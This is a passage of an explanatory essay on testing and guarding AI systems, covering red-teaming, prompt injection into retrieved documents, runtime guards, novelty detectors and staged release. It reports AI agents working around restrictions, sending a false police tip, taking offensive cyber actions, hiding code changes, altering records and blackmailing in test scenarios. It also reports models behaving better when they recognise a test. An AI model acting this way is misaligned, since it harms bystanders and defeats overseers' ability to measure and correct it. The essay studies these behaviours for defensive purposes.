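Searching transcripts is also a form of testing, and it can miss things for the same reasons. Anthropic reported the result of the large scan almost three weeks before it discovered the police tip. A search for serious intrusions may well miss three sentences in a web form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a classifier that intervenes when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The Philadelphia run probably met neither condition, because the model was meant to have web access.

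After these discoveries, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped others, began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, and is modifying its training. It also built tools that blocked every case in the October report when tested on them. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, this result is weak evidence that the tools would block other cases.

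Taking the tests offline protects strangers but makes the tests less like real use. The live web is full of pages that no test designer would think of, such as a murder tip form, while an offline copy contains only pages that somebody has recorded or written. Designers can copy real forms and discard whatever an agent submits, but they then have to invent the website's reply. AISI, which faced the same choice, had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests as standard practice but has since stopped.

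The October report also suggests a scenario that testers can run safely. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Testers can therefore set tasks that an agent cannot complete with its permissions, and check whether it stops and says so. Mehta and colleagues used their AIProbe tool to find impossible tasks so that nobody would blame the agent for failing them, but such tasks may be some of the most informative for testing a language-model agent.

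### Scenarios that start from an objective

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a procedure for designing attack scenarios. In ordinary penetration testing, testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and they succeed if they gain access to something they should not have, such as an account or a server. An AI-enabled system can fail without any such access. One example in the paper is an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. Without stealing a password or changing a database, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. If the assistant follows them, it may rate a serious alert as minor, so that no analyst sees it.

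Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if it makes the AI component behave in a way that violates one of the system's objectives. Their procedure has six steps, shown here for the alert assistant:

1. State the objectives, such as that every serious alert reaches an analyst.
2. Work out which behaviour depends on the model, such as the severity rating.
3. Find the routes by which an attacker could influence that behaviour, including retrieved documents, the assistant's memory and the output of its tools.
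4. Define failure in advance, for example as a serious alert that the assistant rates as minor and does not pass on.
5. Run scenarios that use those routes.
6. Report the evidence that connects the attacker's action to the failure.

The fourth step supplies a test oracle, without which testers might argue afterwards about whether an odd answer mattered. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a wrong answer as a successful attack only if there is a feasible route, a stated assumption about what the attacker can do, behaviour that testers can observe, and a violated objective. They also want test reports to state how often an attack succeeded or under what conditions testers can reproduce it, because one success may not repeat. If planted instructions work in three of 100 runs, an attacker who can plant them in 100 documents has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts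 are independent.

Nobody attacked the model that sent the false murder tip, so that error would not count as a penetration. For critical error testing, the same six steps need to cover ordinary requests and accidents as well as attacks. The third step also depends on testers knowing every route into the system, so it can leave gaps, as any list can. The case for the procedure rests on argument and an illustrative example, with no experiment showing that testers who follow it find more failures than those who do not.

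### Red-teaming and exploration

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, adapting their approach to its responses. Exploratory testers also adapt as they go, but they do not have to act as attackers. They might give the database agent contradictory instructions, interrupt it halfway through a deletion or ask it to undo its work. Both groups can find failures that no scenario describes, because they do not have to decide beforehand which failure to look for.

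The weakness of this freedom is that testers tend to look where they have looked before. Badagi and colleagues write that without a classification of failures, engineers test only for "failures they happen to think of". They list 15 ways AI systems fail, in five categories, and use the list to decide what to test. One category covers answers that sound confident but have no basis in the documents the system retrieved. They also warn about models that appear to follow safety rules but break them in response to particular prompts, which is the kind of failure red-teamers look for.

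One approach divides testing into five layers. The lowest covers ordinary software, which testers can check against fixed expected results. Above it are single AI components, then the behaviour of one agent, then several agents working together, and finally the results for the business. The upper layers are necessary because parts that work separately can fail in combination. For example, one agent might correctly identify duplicate customer records and pass a list of them to a second agent, which correctly deletes every record on the list. If the list includes the copy that the company wanted to keep, the company loses that customer's record entirely.

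Badagi and colleagues regard their strategy as a way to reduce risk, and doubt that testing can prove such a system correct. They recommend running the tests continuously, since a new prompt that improves 90% of cases may make the other 10% worse. They are software consultants, and their advice is a reasonable argument from the properties of language models, but no measured reduction in failures supports it.

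Case studies can show that a failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes actual runs in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was standing in for somebody else. These case studies are intended to give evaluators concrete examples from which to build measurements. If an agent hides a code change in one exploratory run, testers can write a scenario around it and run it several hundred times to measure how often it happens.

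In earlier work, Anthropic researchers found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so developers can evidently reduce a failure once they can measure it. But this progress is on existing scenarios, which makes it weaker evidence about harmful actions in situations that nobody has written down.

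### Agents that test other agents

Writing and judging tests by hand takes a lot of work. The designers of OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks for agents, spent more than 1,800 hours on 369 tasks, or about five hours each. Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, had language-model agents do this work instead. Their system splits each test into four phases and gives each phase to agents that do nothing else:

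1. One agent writes a test from a short description of a feature, and another looks for mistakes in it.
2. A third agent creates the files or emails that the test needs.
3. A fourth starts the tested agent, gives it the request by keyboard and mouse, and records the screen.
4. A fifth looks for changes in the files or mailbox, and a sixth compares all the evidence with the expected behaviour.

In one test, the tested agent had to send third-quarter projections in reply to an email. The reviewing agent noticed that no projections existed, so it added a step to create some. The tested agent sent the reply, but the judging agent found that the tested agent had signed it with the placeholder "[your name]".

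The strict division of labour prevents the tester from taking over the task it is meant to test. Ahmed and colleagues also tried AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, as a tester. When the tested agent failed to back up a folder, AutoGPT stopped testing and tried to make the backup itself. Another alternative, a test script written in advance by a language model, crashed when the tested agent made an error.

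The researchers tested five agents, covering 17 email features, 20 file features and 29 features of a chatbot for personnel questions. Three of the agents handled email, so there were 100 tests if each email agent was tested on all 17 email features. SpecOps delivered its request to the tested agent every time, while the two alternatives did so in 11% and 49.5% of cases. People checked the reported bugs and confirmed 164.

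SpecOps had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of true bugs reported, F the number of false alarms and M the number of bugs missed. SpecOps reported 164 true bugs, so F + M must be about 40. Even if all of these were false alarms, about four-fifths of the reports would be correct. But M includes only bugs that people could see in the recorded runs, so a bug that did not appear in any run does not count as missed.

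This is experimental evidence that agents can find many faults in other agents at low cost. Each test cost less than $0.73 and took less than eight minutes. The results are much weaker evidence about critical errors. The judging agent looked for poor results, false reports to the user and unreasonable demands for help, and a deleted archive would count as one bug, the same as a missing signature. SpecOps also ran each test only once, so an agent that deletes the wrong file in 1% of runs would usually pass.

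Repeating all 100 tests 300 times would cost up to $21,900 and take up to 4,000 hours on one computer, or 40 hours on 100 computers. A company could afford that for an agent with access to its customer records, but it would still test only features that appear in the agent's documentation or in existing collections of tests, from which Ahmed and colleagues drew most of theirs.

### Models that recognise a test

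SpecOps sends all its test emails from the same internet domain and cannot change their time stamps. A capable model could use these oddities to detect that it is being tested. Offline copies of the web may be even easier to detect, because many of their links don't work. An agent can change its behaviour when it detects a test, unlike a pedestrian detector, which cannot use the information that the figure ahead is a dummy.

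If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate its error rate. Suppose an agent makes a critical error in 1% of ordinary runs, recognises 80% of tests and makes no errors in those. It errs in 0.2% of test runs, so it has a 55% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it behaved the same way in tests as in use, that chance would be 5%. After 300 passes, testers using the 3/n rule would conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate was below 1%. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the measured error rate would approach 0.2%.

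A model may also take more risks if it concludes that its situation isn't real. Testers would then overestimate its error rate in ordinary use, but the model would be dangerous whenever it mistook a real situation for a test. This may have happened in the four incidents in Anthropic's September report, where the instructions described a simulation but the targets were real.

Anthropic investigated this by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain what it did. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

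This evidence comes from variations on a single transcript and concerns a model that carried on regardless. It does not measure how often models recognise tests or how much better they behave when they do. The edited transcript was also a test, and the model may still have suspected that it was.

In a larger experiment, testers could run every task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. For the agent that errs in 1% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and 0.2% when it does, they would need about 1,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the price of a SpecOps test, the runs would cost about $2,200. But if the agent recognised both versions as tests, it would behave equally well in both, and testers would wrongly conclude that recognising a test makes no difference.

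## What can protect a system from events that testing did not reach?

Testers can never be sure they have tried everything a system will encounter, so engineers also try to limit the harm it can do when it encounters something new. One way is to add a guard, which is a simpler, separately checked component that watches the AI component and can override it. When it does, the system switches to a fallback.

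### How a guard works

Consider a drone that must stay inside a marked area while an AI component steers it:

1. The AI component proposes an action, such as flying north at 20 metres a second.
2. The guard checks the proposal against a rule, using its own measurements of the drone's position and speed.
3. If the proposal passes, the drone carries it out.
4. If the proposal fails, the guard blocks it, and an ordinary autopilot stops the drone and makes it hover.
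5. Once the drone is safe, the guard can hand control back.

The rule needs only simple physics. Suppose the autopilot takes half a second to respond and can then slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres a second, the drone flies 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres before it stops. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the guard must intervene 55 metres before the boundary.

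The guard stops the drone whatever caused the AI component's mistake, such as a misread reflection or a kind of building that no test included. It therefore protects against many unmodelled events without anybody having to list them. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, and note that a conventional navigation system can check such a boundary and a conventional guidance system can enforce it.

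The US Department of Defense calls this kind of design runtime assurance. In the version described in its February 2025 guidebook, a decision module chooses between the AI component's output and that of a less capable but more dependable model. The module might check whether the system is in a state that was rare during training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. A yes to any of these is a sign that the AI component may be wrong, while the drone's rule checks directly for danger. A system can use both kinds of check. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide their safety monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and add recovery actions for when a guard detects a problem.

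Unmodelled events can affect guards too. If a strong tailwind reduces the drone's deceleration from 5 to 4, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. A guard that intervenes at 55 metres could then let the drone cross the boundary by 10 metres.

### Assuring the guard or the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the case for a system's safety should rest on the guard, because nobody can yet understand an AI component in the detail that a strong case requires. A guard can be short, conventional code that reviewers can read. Guarding a component is also easier than verifying it in advance, because an engineer who verifies it must show that it behaves safely in all circumstances, while a guard checks only those the system actually meets.

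A guard may also need very few measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that engineers can monitor a nuclear reactor's core with a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of everything inside it.

A guard can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an AI component proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the target is no more than one accident in 10 million hours. The guard must stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous proposals. By the 3/n rule, testers could show this if the guard stopped every one of 30,000 dangerous proposals. Without a guard, they would need 30 million hours of testing without an accident. But the 30,000 proposals must be a fair sample of those the AI component makes in real use, and testers can't sample proposals that arise from events they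 have never seen.

The opposing view is that the AI component can itself be made trustworthy. Its supporters train the component carefully, restrict what it can do, examine it with automated tools and count the results as evidence of safety. For a conference in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby looked at company and national safety frameworks for advanced AI and found that none mentioned guards or layered defences. The frameworks relied on weak checks such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model when a check found a problem, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

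There are still good arguments for improving the AI component. A guard without AI may notice a danger only at the last moment and respond abruptly, while a better AI component could avoid the situation altogether. Some tasks also have no simple guard. For example, nobody can write a few lines of ordinary code that check whether a scan shows a tumour.

But evidence that a component deserves trust is still hard to get. According to the National Academies, image classifiers had not achieved much more than 70% accuracy on an established test that uses deliberately altered images. Methods for proving that a network resists small changes to its input do not scale to large networks. Even a successful proof would not show that the network's answers are correct, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered version of an image.

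Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and that designers can combine them. In practice, the choice depends mostly on whether a guard can sense the danger without AI.

A guard's protection also depends on whether its designers have listed the right dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They blame requirements that did not deal properly with some hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. A guard can likewise work exactly as specified and still miss a danger that its designers left out.

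### What the guard can see

The drone's guard needs only a position and a speed, but a guard for the braking car needs data on where people are. If it takes their positions from the same neural network it is supposed to check, it will miss every pedestrian the network misses, even if it calculates stopping distances perfectly.

A radar can avoid this problem because it measures the distance to an object without having to recognise it. A person carrying a mattress may confuse the network, but the radar needs to detect only that something is in the way. Bloomfield and Rushby see radar-based emergency braking as a possible guard, but one with serious limits. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which a forward-looking brake addresses. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency brakes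 helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but gave no protection in side-on collisions at intersections.

A sensitive guard also restricts the AI component. The AI may find a safe way to merge that would bring the car close enough to another vehicle to trigger the brakes. It must then choose a worse manoeuvre, or the guard will stop the car in traffic.

One argument for simple guards is that a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to identify which of the 37 kinds of accident is about to happen. This is persuasive when an object is straight ahead, but less so at an intersection, where braking could leave the car in another vehicle's path.

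Nuclear plants use several layers of protection. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of a safe range, and a separate shutdown system acts if conditions leave that range. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest reliability target. The limitation system mainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

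Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system sees an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat it as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer could use AI to detect objects of any kind, without classifying them, and change lanes early. If the main system alone would trigger the emergency brake once in 50 hours, and the middle layer handled 95% of those situations, hard braking would occur once in 1,000 hours. Nobody would have to prove that the middle layer is extremely reliable, because the brake would still be there when that layer failed. But safety again depends on AI where the brake cannot detect the danger, such as a car approaching from the side.

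They also suggest giving a car several simple guards for different conditions. In slow traffic, it could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead, and reduce speed. The car would then need a reliable way to tell which conditions it is in.

Sometimes it's easier to change the system's task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise cyclists, so engineers can protect it with ordinary safety measures.

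The same reasoning applies to software agents. A guard for the database agent could refuse any deletion unless a restorable copy exists, and could limit the agent to 100 deletions an hour. Ordinary code can check both conditions without interpreting the user's request. A similar rule against submitting web forms would have stopped the false murder tip in Anthropic's evaluation, regardless of the model's goal. Misleading or cruel emails are much harder to guard against, because the guard must interpret language and so probably needs its own language model.

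### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some guards try to detect situations that the AI component's training did not prepare it for. They use a novelty detector, which compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input is too different. The National Academies consider such detectors necessary for any safety-critical system in an open world, such as a city street.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 100,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of familiar inputs. Out of 10 million inputs:

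| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,000. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 105,000 familiar inputs.

In a car that processes 30 images a second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about every three seconds. The car could wait for three flagged images in a row before reacting. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in nine hours. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so one false alarm will often be followed by others. Waiting also delays the response, though at 45 miles per hour the car travels only about 1.3 metres during the two extra images.

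The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. Passengers may tolerate many small reductions in speed, but not an emergency stop every few minutes. False alarms matter even less if the car only saves flagged images for engineers to review later. In the example, a flagged image is about 95 times as likely to be novel as a random one, so the detector saves the engineers a lot of work.

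Developers can also make a detector useless by training it towards the wrong goal. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical weapons sensor whose maker is paid to achieve a high detection rate. The maker therefore penalises missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may become so frequent that soldiers can't use the sensor.

The National Academies conclude in their 2025 assessment that novelty detection is never perfect. This is a judgement about how such detectors work, and no measured error rate supports it. A neural network learns to represent only the image features that help with its training task. A network trained to tell pedestrians from vehicles may learn about legs and wheels but nothing about what people carry. It might then represent a person carrying a long ladder almost the same way as any other pedestrian, so the detector would raise no alarm even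 if the ladder stuck out two metres into the road.

Developers try to reduce this problem by training on more varied data, but they cannot guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter. The assumed detection rate of 95% is therefore hard to establish for real systems. Testers can measure the rate for ladders, mattresses and other objects they have collected, but the result may not hold for objects they have not thought of.

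Bloomfield and Rushby favour a different kind of detector, which predicts what the sensors should report next and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from view, the system might infer that an undetected object, such as a white truck against a cloudy sky, is hiding it. The system could then slow down or change lanes before it recognises the truck. This detector can work without a list of novel objects, provided it predicts well how familiar ones behave. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest assurance from it and would keep a conventional emergency brake as well.

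### Testing the response

A guard and a fallback are additional parts that can fail, so they need tests of their own. The Department of Defense's February guidebook says that testers will need to verify six things:

1. The monitor can tell in real time when the AI component is dependable and when it is not.
2. The system switches to the alternative, and back again, reliably and in time.
3. The alternative does the job adequately in the situations where the system uses it.
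4. The parts do not produce harmful behaviour when they interact.
5. If a person is the alternative, fatigue, inattention, slow responses or bias do not cause problems.
6. The whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

Testers can check much of this by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the system responds. The table gives examples for the braking car.

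| Injected fault | Response that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Unplug the camera | The car notices the missing signal and stops safely |
| Make the camera repeat its last image | The car notices that the image is out of date |
| Delete a pedestrian from the network's output | The radar guard detects the obstacle and brakes |
| Move a pedestrian's reported position by two metres | The guard brakes in time |
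| Cut the radio link to remote staff | The car reaches a safe place without their help |

Deleting the pedestrian is especially useful because testers do not have to find an image that fools the network. The network may miss a pedestrian because of snow, an unusual coat or something nobody has imagined, but the braking code receives the same wrong list each time. Injecting five kinds of wrong output, such as a missing or misplaced pedestrian, in each of the 60 combinations of speed, path, light and obstruction takes only 300 runs. Those runs cover many causes that no scenario describes.

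A guard works only if the cause of the failure does not also affect the guard. Heavy snow might blind the camera and the radar together, and a tester who deletes a pedestrian from the perception output on a clear day will not discover this. Testers should therefore inject some faults in pairs, as the Cruise dragging incident shows. They should also test some fallbacks with a whole fleet, because Waymo's procedure for dark traffic lights broke down only when many cars needed help at once.

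The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains binding procedures for testing AI-enabled military systems, defines negative testing as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs. It also requires test organisations to connect real equipment to simulations so that they can safely explore what happens when parts fail or work badly. For example, cutting an armed drone's radio link over a town to see how it responds would endanger people.

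A human fallback is especially hard to test. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely, and even a correct warning may not help. In 1989, a fan blade broke in an engine on a British Midland airliner, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots assumed from their experience of older models that the smoke came from the right engine, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments had correctly indicated a problem with the left engine. It later failed, and 47 people died. Testers therefore need to check what people do after an alarm, as well as whether the alarm sounds.

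Tests outside the operational design domain need a different pass criterion. If a car is designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather, testers can drive it into fog or keep it on the road until dusk. The car passes if it detects that conditions have changed and reaches what the standards call a minimal risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the National Academies point out that it may need computer vision to detect fog. The component that checks whether the AI can be trusted is then also subject to AI errors.

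Fault injection still depends on a list of faults, and tests of this kind had missed all the severe failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

### General rules for new situations

Stopping isn't always the best response to something new. Marron and colleagues propose design principles that should help autonomous systems respond sensibly to situations their developers did not predict. Engineers would give a system general rules, such as slowing down when it cannot understand what is happening. They would separately define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for that machine. A car on a highway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard could stop at once.

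Marron and colleagues apply several of their principles to the yard vehicle whose narrow route is blocked by a large unknown object. After it stops, the vehicle could examine the object with its cameras, search the internet for similar pictures and gently push the object to see if it moves. They call this probing, and point out that the vehicle may need sensors or a robotic arm that its ordinary deliveries do not require. If the object is an empty cardboard box, the vehicle can push it aside. Otherwise it can go round or call for help.

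Other principles would help in the same situation. The vehicle should record what it has tried so that it does not keep pushing an object that won't move. If it has access to the yard's security cameras, it might detect the blockage before it sets off and choose another route. It should also be able to identify whom to ask for help and what to tell them, and let a passer-by warn it of a danger it has not detected.

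These suggestions are reasonable, but Marron and colleagues support them with examples and discussion rather than experiments. A general rule can also be wrong in a particular case. Pushing an unknown object is safe if it is a box but not if it is a person under a sheet. Pulling over after a collision made the Cruise accident worse. A developer could test the rules by having people outside the project choose the objects in secret. The vehicle would pass if it avoided harm, whether or not it identified the object.

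### What official guidance asks for

ISO 21448, which covers failures in road vehicles that occur without a fault, divides scenarios into four groups according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, a low sun that blinds the camera is a known hazardous scenario, and an empty road on a clear day is a known harmless one. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe by improving the design, and they search for unknown hazardous ones. Unknown harmless scenarios need no repair, but developers can't tell beforehand which unknown scenarios are harmless.

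ISO (2022) includes separate activities for evaluating known scenarios, unknown scenarios and residual risk, the risk that remains after all improvements. Unlike the preliminary 2019 version, it also includes a stage for monitoring vehicles in use and resolving the problems this reveals.

The standard does not set a number for acceptable residual risk. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report by the vehicle-testing standards organisation ASAM, summarised a draft under which developers should show that a vehicle is safe in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". In ISO's examples, a reasonable level of risk is one accident per X kilometres, and a vehicle might have to complete an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The developer has to choose X and Y. If X is one million, the developer would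 need about three million kilometres of driving without an accident under the 3/n rule.

There is a case for leaving X open, because a parking assistant and a robotaxi create very different risks. ISO also defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", which engineers cannot calculate. But leaving X open means two companies can follow the same standard and produce very different amounts of evidence. ASAM also noted that the draft did not explain how developers should combine simulation, test tracks and real driving, a combination ASAM considers crucial.

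The Department of Defense's manual goes further on test data by requiring testers to keep an independent dataset that developers never see, with examples both like and unlike the training data. Test plans must also account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. The manual suggests judging whether tests are adequate by how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operations, but it sets no threshold for either. It also doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature. The manual therefore doesn't cover language-model agents, which have some of the longest lists of possible actions.

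The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks contain recommendations, not binding rules. The February guidebook says that a monitor should identify "reliably" when an AI component is dependable, but does not specify how often the monitor may be wrong. The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, recommends methods including runtime assurance, tests of failure paths and boundaries, and testing after acceptance.

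The National Academies say that systems in open worlds must detect novelty and "respond appropriately", but they do not specify a required detection rate. If a car encounters a new kind of vehicle, they say, its developers should then collect training and test examples of it, retrain the network and change how the car plans its route around such vehicles. The National Academies consider this cycle a requirement because no training set will include everything that appears later.

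None of these goals is unreasonable, but a developer can claim to have met most of them without saying what result would have counted as a failure. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking developers to choose and justify numerical criteria before testing begins.

### Monitoring and repair in the field

Once a system is in use, its operators can learn from problems much smaller than accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a safety case might claim that a car will not hit pedestrians, partly because it keeps at least one metre away from them. Each time a car comes closer, it records a violation. If one car has far more violations than the others, its sensors may be dirty. If violations rise across the fleet, the software or the safety case may be at fault.

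Violations are much more common than collisions, so operators can detect a change in the violation rate sooner. If a fleet normally records 100 violations a week, a rise to 200 is very unlikely to be chance, provided the violations are independent and the amount of driving stays the same. If the fleet normally has one collision a year, operators would need years of records to detect the same doubling. Hospitals could have used a similar count for Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts per patient more than doubled when COVID-19 arrived.

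This indicator is incomplete because a car cannot record how close it came to a pedestrian it never detected. Operators can partly compensate by comparing camera and radar data and by investigating complaints from the public. The Department of Defense's manual also requires timely detection of changes in input data. It says testers should support automatic alerts and the ability to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version, though an earlier version may not be safer if conditions have changed since its release.

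Monitoring can achieve a lot when operators report problems promptly and investigators look for causes, as they do in aviation. Regulators can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all, as the US regulator did with the 737 MAX. In a statistical model by Bishop, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run under plausible assumptions, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This is less reassuring for AI components, because a retrained network can lose abilities that the old one had. Operators need to repeat their tests after each repair and keep watching the indicators.

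### Release in stages, and who bears the risk

Developers can limit the harm from unknown problems by releasing a system to a few users at first and expanding only if it performs well. Each stage also tests the system on real roads, where events occur that nobody modelled.

However, a good record at one stage is weak evidence that a much larger stage will be safe. Suppose ten cars each drive 100 miles a day for 100 days without injuring anyone. By the 3/n rule, their 100,000 miles show with 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below 30 per million miles, which is nearly 40 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If the true rate were that high and the developer expanded to 100 cars for the next 100 days, the cars would injure about 30 people unless somebody stopped them earlier.

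Koopman, the critic whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, objects to staged release when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it if there are sound reasons to trust the system before the first stage, such as a guard that engineers have verified. Those reasons are weaker for the parts of a car's task that only AI can perform, so a developer should expand the release more slowly. A simple rule would limit the next stage to about as many miles as the cars have already driven safely. Without other evidence, 100,000 miles with no injuries give about an even chance of no injuries in the next 100,000.

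Early users bear a greater risk per mile even when the method is sound. The first year's evidence has to cover only a few systems, but as use grows, the evidence must support a lower failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as long as the initial risk is already tolerable.

The September guidebook points out that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The people near the machine still face the physical danger, and many of them are not users. Residents of the first city to receive a robotaxi service are exposed to faults that will be repaired before the service reaches later cities. They may also face harms that collision counts leave out. San Francisco, for example, has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency workers. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument addresses how large the early risk may be,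 but not whether those residents should have a say in accepting it. Unlike passengers, who can decline to ride in an experimental car, pedestrians on the same streets cannot opt out.
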